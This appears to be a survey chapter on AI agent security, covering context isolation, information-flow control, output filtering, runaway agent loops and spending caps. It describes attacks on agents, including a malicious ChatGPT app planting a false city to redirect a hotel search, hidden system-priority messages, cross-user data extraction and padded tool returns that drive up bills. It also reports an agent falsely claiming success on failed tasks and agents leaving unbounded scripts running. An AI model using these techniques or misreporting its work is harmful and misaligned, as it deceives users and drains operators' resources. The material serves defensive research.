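The credential limits what the agent can retrieve, but it doesn't separate the data already in the context window. Operating systems solved a similar problem by giving each running program, or process, its own memory. Processes can't read each other's memory, so they exchange data only through explicit channels.

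In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the operating system's kernel and the context window to memory. They tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. None had an equivalent of process isolation. Tools called one after another shared a context, so one tool's output could influence the next tool.

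One user could also extract another user's data from all four agents. Most of these tests used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts. With GPT-5.5 in IronClaw, the same attack failed within the researchers' token budget, so the choice of model makes some difference.

Ordinary methods, such as giving each user a separate session store and workspace, could prevent much of the leakage between users. Isolating tools within a session is harder. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context, with explicit inputs and outputs and only the data it needs.

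### ChatGPT Apps

Phones isolate apps from one another. Android gives each app a separate system identity and checks its permissions when it communicates with other apps, and iOS confines each app to a sandbox. By contrast, ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, puts apps from different companies into one conversation with a shared context. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 888 of these apps in May 2026.

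One experiment used two test apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and an honest one that books hotels. The user asks the malicious app about Tokyo. It answers correctly but also adds a message to the conversation claiming that the user is really going to Osaka. When the user later asks for hotels, the model sends the hotel app a search for Osaka. The user will probably blame the hotel app or ChatGPT for the mistake.

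The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models that Wang and colleagues tested, although one needed different wording. They don't give success rates, and a real attacker would first have to get the app through OpenAI's review.

They also found undocumented options that let an app give its message the priority of a system instruction and hide the message from the user. OpenAI ruled their report out of scope for its bounty programme, and the options still worked in May 2026.

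Under STRIDE, the wrong city counts as tampering. The shared context could also cause information disclosure, since a planted instruction might make the model include one app's data in a summary and send it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe this attack but did not test it.

### The case for sharing context

OpenAI's design benefits users who combine apps. They can find a flight with one app and then ask another to add the departure to a calendar, because the model has seen the flight details. Comparing a hotel app's prices with a rewards app's offers also requires information from both.

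Strict isolation can make an agent less useful. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool a separate model. On tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT's success rate fell by up to 34%, and it wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases. Ji and colleagues were comparing it with their own system, so an independent test would be useful.

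Wang and colleagues also argue that removing the function that posts messages to the conversation would break a substantial fraction of apps, but by their own count only 75 of the 888 apps used it. They still favour isolating apps and requiring the user's permission before data passes between them.

Sharing only a small part of the data may provide much of the benefit. Alice's assistant has to combine her flight time with her calendar, but it can compare hotel descriptions without knowing about her hospital appointment.

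### Separate contexts

A less drastic form of isolation is to delegate part of a task to a subagent with a fresh context. In the systems tested in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a specialist subagent receives only the text that the main agent sends it, which may leave out the original request and the other specialists' results. *CORPGEN* (2026) uses a similar design to improve the quality of work. Its research subagent browses the web and returns a structured report, which keeps the subagent's intermediate reasoning out of the main context.

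Separate context windows protect private information only if the messages between agents leave it out. Li and Xu note that delegating agents typically pass on the full conversation even when the subagent needs very little of it. Restricting these messages to a fixed form, like the one Alice's assistant uses for hotel searches, prevents this.

The results a subagent returns are harder to control. An operating system's kernel can pass on a message without interpreting it, but a model has to read a subagent's report to check it for planted instructions, and may follow them. Wang and colleagues conclude that even ideal isolation would leave this return path open to some attacks. Restricting the subagent's output, for example to a price and a date, leaves much less room for an attack, but the main agent also loses any useful explanation.

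Isolation can also hide a harmful plan. A specialist that receives one innocent-looking piece of a task may have no reason to refuse it. Isolation also takes extra computation, because the model has to process each subagent's context before the subagent can start. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces this delay by preparing most of that context in advance.

### Tracking information flow

Information-flow control keeps more data together but tracks where it goes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general method. The system labels each piece of data, carries the labels forward as the agent works, and detects flows that break its rules. For example, Alice's appointment might be labelled "private" and a hotel's description "untrusted". A rule could then prevent private data from reaching the hotel agent.

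A model's output can mix information from everything in its context window. If the output inherits every label in the window, one note labelled private makes all later messages private, and the assistant can no longer, for example, contact a hotel. Developers therefore need safe rules for removing labels, which the survey identifies as an open problem. The survey also finds that existing methods can add substantial delays.

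*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares several designs. CaMeL separates the agent's sequence of actions from the outside data it handles, which limits how that data can change the agent's behaviour. FIDES attaches labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces them while the agent runs.

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, tracks how information moves through agents, tools and databases. It then applies fixed rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user. It stopped every attack in their benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues assumed that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them, so their results provide little evidence about accidental leaks such as the weather query.

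Software that tracks exact copies of data will miss paraphrases and cases where untrusted text changes the agent's decision without appearing in the tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool built to find both. It compares the meaning of a tool call with the meaning of earlier sources. If it finds no match, it replaces a suspect source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call.

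On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, so the comparison probably favours it. NeuroTaint works from logs after the agent has acted, so it can help a team trace a leak but can't stop one.

### Filtering the output

An output filter inspects what the agent is about to send. It has to check tool calls as well as replies, since the weather query leaks the name of the cancer centre even if the reply contains only a forecast.

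Li and Xu's ToolMinimize intercepts each call and removes or generalises unnecessary details. For example, it would replace the cancer centre's address with "New York, NY". In a test on 307 calls, it reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and all the calls remained valid. It typically added less than two milliseconds.

It still misses many direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The standard version recognised only about 43% of them, and an optional language-processing component raised this to 74%. Baig and colleagues' filter uses the names of database columns to decide what to mask, so it would miss a phone number in a column called "notes".

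Even a filter that recognised every private detail would miss some leaks, because the model may already have used the data to choose an action. Suppose a hotel's description tells booking agents to request a ground-floor room for anyone with a health problem. Alice's assistant reads this along with her hospital appointment and requests a ground-floor room. The request contains no medical information, so the filter lets it through, but the hotel can infer that she has a health problem. To prevent this, the harness has to keep the appointment out of the context in which the model reads hotel descriptions.

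## Loops that run without a limit

In the threat model of Alice's travel assistant, the assistant and a hotel agent kept asking each other for confirmation until a counter in the dispatcher stopped them. Neither program would have ended the exchange on its own.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions with no effective bound. A feedback path is a route through the system that returns to its start, for example from a model call to a tool return and on to the next model call. Costly actions include calls to models, tools and other agents. State-growing actions add to what the system keeps between rounds, usually the message history. A bound is a limit on steps, time, calls or spending that is enforced from outside the model.

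Every agent runs in a loop. A long loop may be doing useful work, but a loop with no limit is a flaw. This flaw can go unnoticed for years as long as the model happens to stop in time.

### A loop inside one function

Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions sends requests to models from the company Moonshot and handles web searches along the way:

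1. The function sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a field in the reply that gives the reason why the model stopped writing. One possible value means that the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the field still has the value for tool use, the function returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.

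The loop ends when the model returns any other stop reason, but it has no limit on rounds, tool calls or time. A reviewer might mistake the code's break statement for a safeguard, but it only exits the inner loop over the requested tools, and the outer loop then calls the model again.

The loop is also easy to overlook because it is inside a function that the rest of the program treats as a single model call. A step limit in the agent's main loop would probably count all of its rounds as one step.

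### Retries, conversations and delegation

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 such failures in public code and sorted them by pattern.

| Pattern | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

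The Bisheng function belongs to the second row. Retries are slightly more common, perhaps because retrying is normally good practice. LiteRAG, another project, asks a model for a plan and retries until it can parse the answer. It discards the parsing errors, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake will keep receiving the same request. When an assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty reply, it adds an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again. Each failed attempt lengthens the conversation, which could make the next attempt harder if the length was the problem.

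Conversations between agents can last a long time, because each message gives the other agent a reason to reply. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

With recursive delegation, the chain can return to an agent already involved or keep creating new agents. These patterns also combine, since a retry at the top of a chain restarts everything below it.

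### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues found the 68 failures with IAL-Scan, a program that analyses an agent's source code without running it. Many agent loops don't look like loops in the code, because a framework (a toolkit for building agents) connects the parts internally. IAL-Scan therefore translates code written for eight common frameworks into one format and builds a graph of what can trigger what. It looks for cycles in the graph that reach actions that are costly or increase the amount of stored state, then checks whether each cycle has a limit. Finally, a language model discards candidates that look harmless.

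The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 repositories of Python agent software. Its graph analysis produced 340 candidate failures in 264 projects, which the language model reduced to 74 findings. Two of the researchers read the code for each finding and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, so it doesn't show how many loops IAL-Scan missed. To look for missed cases, the researchers ran two other methods based on GPT-5.5 and reviewed 239 places that only those methods had flagged. Seven were real failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known cases. But the search covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it could not reveal missed loops in the other 6,285. Even the better comparison method found only 50 of the 68 failures confirmed for IAL-Scan, so it may well have overlooked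 loops that IAL-Scan also overlooked.

The language model also adds some variation. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, which is best read as a minimum for this kind of software. The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, so their figures don't measure how often these loops have run out of control.

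### Why reading the code can't settle whether a loop ends

The value that ends the loop in Bisheng's function comes from the model, and the code does not determine what the model will return. A programmer therefore cannot prove from the code that the loop will end, as they could for a loop that counts to ten. The same code might finish quickly with one model and keep going with another, or start looping after the provider updates the model.

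Testing only gives an estimate of how long a loop will run. If the model had an independent 10% chance of finishing in each round, about 7% of runs would still be going after 25 rounds. Real rounds aren't independent, because a model that has just failed reads almost the same text again, so the true figure could be much higher.

IAL-Scan avoids the problem by checking whether a bound would stop the loop whatever the model returned. It does not count an exit that the model controls as a bound. The answer is usually in the code, although it can be hard to find. In all six false positives, the reviewers found a bound that IAL-Scan had failed to trace, such as a framework's default limit of three rounds.

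The method does not cover loops that have a limit but achieve nothing before they reach it. An agent with a limit of 1,000 steps would pass the check even if it wasted all of them.

### Loops between live agents

Shapira and colleagues tried to create loops among their OpenClaw agents. They got the idea from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, assumed they were stuck and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

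The simplest attempt to start an endless loop failed. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor that same file, so every check would cause another change. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had an end condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

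In another attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The nine-day exchange used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, a pair of coding agents without a token limit used an average of 34,606 tokens on a single programming problem. The whole exchange therefore used fewer tokens than two such problems, and an alarm for unusual spending would probably have missed it. The $47,000 loop was also a conversation between two agents and lasted about as long, so duration is a poor guide to cost.

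The background scripts are harder to catch. They can run without calling a model, so a token count doesn't include them. They also continue after the agent's turn has ended, so a limit on the agent's steps doesn't stop them. The machine would need its own rule, such as an expiry time for every process or scheduled job that an agent starts.

#### Storage that keeps growing

Agents can also exhaust storage without a loop. Another researcher asked Doug and Mira, agents she did not own, to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent kept a file about her that grew with every message. She then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the agents' owner confirmed that the mail server was overloaded. The agents had not told him that their storage use was growing.

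About 100 MB of attachments might have overwhelmed such a small server even without an agent. The memory file is better evidence of an agent failure, because one request from a stranger committed the owner to storage with no upper limit. A limit per run wouldn't help, since each email can start a new run, so the owner would need a storage quota for each sender.

### Tasks that wait forever in A2A

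Two of the flaws that Lotfi and colleagues found in the A2A specification cause the opposite problem, in which the agents stop making progress. In circular delegation, Alice's assistant might give a task to a hotel agent, which gives part of it to a booking agent, which asks Alice's assistant for help. If each agent waits for the next one to finish, none of them can finish. The assistant may not recognise the request as part of its own task, because A2A does not pass the original user's identity along the chain.

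The other flaw is that a paused task has no time limit. The specification doesn't require the task to end if nobody answers the agent's request. If someone does answer, the agent can pause again, and this cycle can also repeat without limit.

A step limit doesn't stop agents that are waiting for each other in a circle, because they take no steps. Only a deadline will end the task. If the agents start new work for each request instead of waiting, the same circle becomes a runaway loop. Passing a deadline and a maximum number of handovers along with the task would deal with both cases if every company in the chain respected them.

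### A limit on each agent is not a limit on the whole

Most developers already have access to limits. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all offered an iteration limit and a timeout. But Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes omit these limits, disable them or put them in the wrong place.

Suppose one agent writes a report and another evaluates it, sending it back until it is good enough. If the writer can make up to ten model calls per draft but nothing limits the number of drafts, the total number of calls is unlimited. An effective limit has to cover the whole feedback loop, including the evaluator.

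Delegation makes the gap much larger. Suppose each agent may make 25 calls, and each call may start another agent with the same limit. The first agent makes 25 calls and so starts 25 agents. These make 625 calls and start 625 more agents, which make 15,625 calls. With three levels, the total is

25 + 25² + 25³ = 25 + 625 + 15,625 = 16,275 calls

Each agent has stayed within its limit, but a fourth level would add another 390,625 calls. Reducing each agent's limit to 10 would cut the three-level total to 1,110, but the total would still grow about tenfold with each new level.

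### One budget for the whole tree

The solution is to give the whole tree of agents one budget. If Alice's employer allows 200 calls for a booking, the harness can keep a single counter and subtract one for every call by any agent. When the counter reaches zero, all the agents stop.

Alternatively, each agent can divide its own budget among the agents it starts. For every agent A, the rule is

calls reserved for A + budgets given to A's subagents ≤ A's own budget

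If the first agent has a budget of 200 calls, it might keep 50 and give 50 to each of three subagents. If one of those subagents gives 20 calls to a helper, the subagent has 30 left. Because each agent subtracts the calls it gives away from its own budget, the whole tree can never make more than 200 calls, however many levels it has.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for several resources at once, and its method checks the division before the first model call. Retries draw on the same budget, so an agent can't get more calls by failing.

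Dividing a call budget into fixed shares can waste calls, since one subagent may run out while another has 40 left. Ye and Tan's system returns unused amounts to a common pool. In their test on 50 research topics, the budgets given to subagents never exceeded the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a 40,000-token allowance before the system stopped it, because the system can check usage only between calls, and a call's usage is unknown until it ends.

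#### Counting correctly when agents run in parallel

A shared counter can fail if several agents use it at the same moment. Two agents might both read that one call is left, and each make a call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this mistake with a counter that had no lock, and the agents exceeded their budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when a lock made each agent wait its turn to update the counter.

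Refunds can also cause agents to overspend. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a budget of two payments divided between two agents. One agent makes its payment. The other sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the system assumes the payment failed and returns it to the budget. The first agent spends the refund, and then the delayed payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

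Zhu and Wang propose keeping the amount reserved until there is proof of what happened to the payment. A timeout may end the wait, but it doesn't show that the payment failed. However, this approach may lock some of the budget for a long time, or permanently if nobody can establish the outcome.

Delegation doesn't always form a tree, because two agents may ask the same specialist to combine their results. If both pass on a reference to the same 50 calls, the specialist must not count them as 100.

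All these methods require control over every agent in the tree. Alice's employer can't count the model calls that a hotel company's agent makes, so it can only limit how many messages it sends that agent and how long it waits for an answer.

### Four ways to stop a loop

Developers still have to choose the size of a shared budget, and any fixed limit will be too small for some legitimate tasks. They therefore combine the budget with other methods, which fail in different ways.

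| Method | What can get past it | How it can fail on a legitimate long task |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Tasks that are waiting, and scripts left running | Stops the agent just before it finishes |
| Timeout | Many calls in a short time | Stops the agent because an outside service is slow |
| Detection of repeated actions | Loops in which the wording changes | Mistakes routine repetition for a loop |
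| Progress check | Activity that looks productive but serves no purpose | Flags a slow search that has not found anything yet |

#### Step limits and timeouts

Ye and Tan tested round and token limits on a pair of agents, one that tried to solve 70 programming problems and one that reviewed its solutions. With at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens, the agents used 90% fewer tokens than with six rounds and no token limit, but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop. The limited agents also received updates on their remaining budget, which may explain some of the reduction in tokens.

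In another of their experiments, which used logic puzzles, 26% of attempts ran out of time before the agent could answer with a 30-second timeout, compared with 10% with a 90-second timeout. The 90-second setting also let the model reason for longer, so the timeout was not the only difference.

A timeout must also apply to the right period. The exchange between Ash and Flux needed a deadline for the whole conversation, because a limit of one minute per reply would not have ended it if every reply took a few seconds.

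#### Detecting repeated actions

Detecting repetition can stop an obvious loop long before it reaches a step limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes tried repeatedly to read a file that didn't exist. Its developers found that iteration limits stopped these loops too late, so they gave each tool call a fingerprint based on its content, which lets the harness catch this kind of loop within three repetitions. The harness first warns the agent, and if the same call recurs, it pauses and asks the user what to do.

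In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of samples. Another got stuck in its reasoning, and by turn 71 it was repeating that it was giving up, without doing so. A detector that looked only at tool calls could miss this second kind of loop.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that one cause of repeated calls is that the harness may lose the record of an earlier call when it summarises a long history. They compared 300 such histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 48.8% of samples when the record was missing and in 3.3% when it was there.

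Their results also show that stopping an agent at its first repetition would end many runs that would otherwise succeed. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated even one call and got the same result. Across six models with shortened histories, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. About 40% of looping runs therefore succeeded, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure was 52%.

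Some tasks require repetition. An agent waiting for a hotel to confirm a room may have to check the booking's status ten times and get the same answer nine times. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer screen, handles this with two checks. A simple rule flags a third scroll or wait within a few actions, and a language model then judges whether the agent is stuck. The system doesn't show the model the rule's result, so that the model's judgement is more independent.

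Blocking a repeated tool call stops the tool from running again, but the model call that proposed it has already happened. When Chen and colleagues refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before. Training the model on its own loops worked much better, reducing the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% with a similar success rate. The trained model still needs a limit because some of its runs loop.

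#### Checking for progress

Repetition detectors would have missed the exchange between Ash and Flux because the agents kept writing new messages. A progress check instead tests whether an agent is getting closer to its goal.

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it has finished a task. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those failures. In some, it had written that it was going in circles before it reported that it was done.

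Kumar and colleagues therefore built a monitor that runs outside the agent. It combines signals including how much text the agent produces, how often it mentions changing its approach, and whether the screen shows anything new. The monitor raised an alarm in 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. The early warnings were useful, but the monitor missed more than half of the failures.

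Long tasks are especially difficult for this approach because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. When Kumar and colleagues judged complete runs, the amount of text alone predicted failure almost as well as their combined score. A monitor trained on short tasks may therefore treat an unusually long one as a failure, so the team using it has to recalibrate it when the work changes.

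A progress check can also approve the wrong kind of progress. Ash and Flux produced a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and a monitor that looked for new results might have accepted it. To catch the problem, the monitor would have needed to check whether anyone had requested the protocol.

#### Combining the methods

The less reliable methods work best as early warnings, with a hard limit behind them. For example, when *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for processing genetic data, repeats a tool call, its harness prompts it to stop and summarise its results. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent carried on until it reached its maximum number of calls.

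When a legitimate long task reaches its limit, how the harness responds matters as much as how high the limit is. If the harness saves the agent's work and asks for permission to continue, a limit that is too low only causes a delay. If it ends the run without saving the work, the user may lose hours of progress and have to restart the task. Extensions need a limit too, and a person or program outside the loop should grant them, because an agent that can extend its own limit can run indefinitely.

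## How repeated calls multiply cost, and how spending is capped

A limit on the number of calls controls an agent's bill only loosely, because later calls in a run cost more than earlier ones. Providers usually charge for every token a model reads or writes, and an agent's model rereads the earlier conversation on every call.

### The cost of a long run

Suppose the first call reads a prompt of P tokens, containing the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each tool return then adds T tokens, and the harness keeps all of them. The second call reads P + T tokens, the third reads P + 2T, and the nth reads P + (n − 1)T. For N calls, the total is

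input tokens = N·P + N(N − 1)/2·T

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with its square, so doubling a long run makes that term about four times as large. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,500:

- 20 calls process 40,000 + 190 × 1,500 = 325,000 tokens.
- 40 calls process 80,000 + 780 × 1,500 = 1,250,000 tokens.

The longer run contains only 60,500 tokens of distinct text, so the model reads the average token about 21 times.

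The formula leaves out the model's output, which also joins the history. A fuller version would add it to T, and providers often charge more for output than for input. The prompt stops growing when the context window is full. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, the prompt in this example reaches the limit at the 133rd call. If the harness then trims the prompt only as much as it must, the run can continue, and every further call costs close to the maximum.

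Splitting a run of 40 calls into two runs of 20 cuts the tokens processed by about half, to 650,000, provided the second run can start from a fresh 2,000-token prompt. A long tool return adds more to the total the earlier it arrives. In a 40-call run, the model processes a return from the first call 39 times, but a return from the second-to-last call only once.

### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits agents because each prompt mostly repeats the previous one and adds new text at the end. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, 0.1 times to read it back.

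The table applies Anthropic's rates to the example, assuming that caching works perfectly. One unit is the normal price of one input token.

| Calls | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 325,000 | 67,575 | 79% |
| 40 | 1,250,000 | 194,575 | 84% |
| 80 | 4,900,000 | 628,575 | 87% |

Caching removes most of the cost but does not change how it grows. Doubling the number of calls from 40 to 80 still multiplies the cost by 3.2, and the factor for each doubling approaches four as runs get longer.

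The discount is also easy to lose. If a harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, nothing after it will match the cache. An agent that waits ten minutes for a reply may pay the storage price again.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the savings from caching in 500 agent sessions that began with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Costs fell significantly on all four models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching only the instructions improved both cost and speed most consistently. This discounts P in the formula but leaves T at full price, so it should help least in very long runs.

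### Denial of wallet

Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for large amounts of metered computation. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a developer's code on demand and charges for the running time. A flood of requests from an attacker slows or crashes an ordinary server, but a serverless platform adds capacity to handle it, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the extra running time.

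*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines a denial-of-wallet attack as the intentional, mass and continual use of serverless functions to exhaust the victim's finances. It points out that a program sending requests at a modest rate for months could stay below any limit on requests per second and look like a genuine customer. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett knew of no publicly recorded attack at the time, so they derived the likely methods from attacks on ordinary servers.

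With an agent, the attacker may not need to send any requests at all. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who has taken over a service that the victim's agent already uses, such as a document search. (They are not the team behind *The Show-Up Attack*.) The attacker controls only what the service returns:

1. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent calls the search tool, as its permissions allow.
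2. The service returns a plausible page with a lot of padding and a note that the results continue on the next page.
3. The harness adds the whole return to the conversation history.
4. The model reads the history and asks for the next page. The provider charges the victim for all the text, including the old padding.
5. The cycle continues until the model or a limit ends it.

The attacker has none of the victim's passwords or keys. Every request is authorised, and the user may still get the right answer. An availability monitor would show nothing unusual. STRIDE's closest category is denial of service, even though the service may never become unavailable.

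Agents can also overspend without an attacker, as in the $47,000 exchange between research agents. Khan's *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets.

### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues first checked that padding in a tool return is sent to the model in later calls. They gave GPT-5.5 a three-page search task and added 400 tokens of padding to the first tool return only. Each of the next three calls contained between 404 and 407 extra tokens. When they padded every return, the excess rose from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens, as the formula predicts. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated the excess, and the agent still completed the task.

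The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B from 2024. Some attacks returned a steady amount of padding. Others varied the padding's format, started with a little padding and added more, or prompted the model to write long analyses. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

That ratio exaggerates the difference between an attack and ordinary use, because any long run processes its own history repeatedly. Ordinary GPT-4o sessions reached a ratio of 209. The harmless 40-call run in the example has a ratio of 625, and lengthening its starting prompt to 20,000 tokens would reduce the ratio to 98.5 without making the run cheaper.

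Zhang and colleagues had prices for 69 attacked sessions, which cost $0.82 on average and at most $3.404. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. The attack could affect every session that uses the compromised tool. For 10,000 such sessions a day, the averages imply a daily bill of about $8,200 instead of $140. However, the ordinary sessions had a different task, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

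Most of the expense came from keeping the agent running. Among sessions with exactly four rounds, attacked sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more than ordinary ones. Models that stopped early also limited the damage. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions with steady padding ended within two rounds, and their total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. Attacks that started small kept the model running longer, and total input averaged 386 times that of the first call.

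### Full, compressed and deleted history

Deleting old tool returns is an obvious defence, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4 to compare three ways of handling history on 12 small calculations, such as adding or sorting values from three tool returns. In one version of the tasks, the agent needed facts from earlier returns to find the answer.

| History | What the harness kept from earlier returns | Tasks solved when earlier facts were necessary |
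|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole text | At least 10 of 12 with each model |
| Compressed | A short summary of facts, written by fixed code | 10 of 12 with one model, 11 of 12 with the other |
| Deleted | Only a note of where the return came from | 2 of 12 with each model |

In the other version, where each return repeated the facts so far, full history cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than compressed or deleted history. These figures take caching into account, which probably partly explains why cost rose less than input. Rewriting old returns changes the text the cache has to match, so compression can lose some of the caching discount.

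Longer runs should benefit more. Suppose the harness in the example keeps the newest return in full and cuts each older one from 1,500 tokens to 150. Over forty calls, the model would then process about 250,000 tokens instead of 1,250,000. The total still grows with the square of the number of calls, but much more slowly.

Compression is probably harder outside these tests. Fixed code can extract the facts from a return with a known format, but a web page has no such format, and the harness may be unable to identify which sentence the agent will need ten calls later. A model could write the summary, but this would cost extra, and the model could follow instructions hidden in the page.

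### Why the reported multipliers can't be ranked

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes the model write more rather than read more. A malicious tool server required several calls with long, pointless arguments before it returned the real result. In the largest case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The agents usually still finished the task. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 96.2% of attacked queries on one benchmark, compared with 98.1% of ordinary ones.

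This attack also cut the speed of an ordinary job by about half when Zhou and colleagues ran one on the same machines. For a company that runs its own models, the attack could therefore act as a conventional denial of service.

The experiments used a simulator and queries that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack in a full installation of OpenClaw. The attack was packaged as a skill, a set of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. An early version of the study reported about 6 to 7 times the normal token use. The current version reports 2.74 to 16.40 times the normal input across three models.

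The models in the OpenClaw tests had a shell, and some wrote scripts to generate the long arguments. This saved output tokens, but the agent still had to reread its growing history. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest attack raised input from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, while output rose only from 267 to 1,273. About 91% of the input under attack came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input bill would still be about 16 times as high as usual. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest attack raised the list-price cost from $0.19 to $1.01, and the agent didn't return the expected result.

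*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a tool that generates requests meant to make an agent fill its memory or disk. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. In one agent, a 30-second timeout limited each download to roughly 300 MB, and another rule limited the number of turns per session. But the agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. Filling the 10 GB disk that many of the test agents had would take fewer than 35 downloads.

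| Source | What the figure measures | Result | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input in a session, divided by the input of its first call | Up to 14,293 times | Purpose-built test program, six model families |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output per attacked query, divided by output per ordinary query | 66 to 658 times | Simulator, six models |
| Dong and colleagues | Total input under attack, divided by total input for an ordinary request | 2.74 to 16.40 times | Full OpenClaw installation, three models |
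| Luo and colleagues | Number of flaws that let an attacker exhaust memory or disk | 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents | Open-source agents, mostly on minimal hardware |

The first three figures have different denominators, so a larger multiplier doesn't mean a more expensive attack. The figure of 658 is large partly because the ordinary answer was only 87 tokens long, while OpenClaw's multipliers are small partly because an ordinary request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The fourth figure counts flaws, and finding one that fills a disk doesn't show how large a model bill would be.

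### Four limits in the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which the harness checks before every model call. The limits can be set at three levels of strictness, and the table shows the middle one.

| Limit | What the harness measures | Moderate setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input tokens | 20,000 per round and 50,000 per session |
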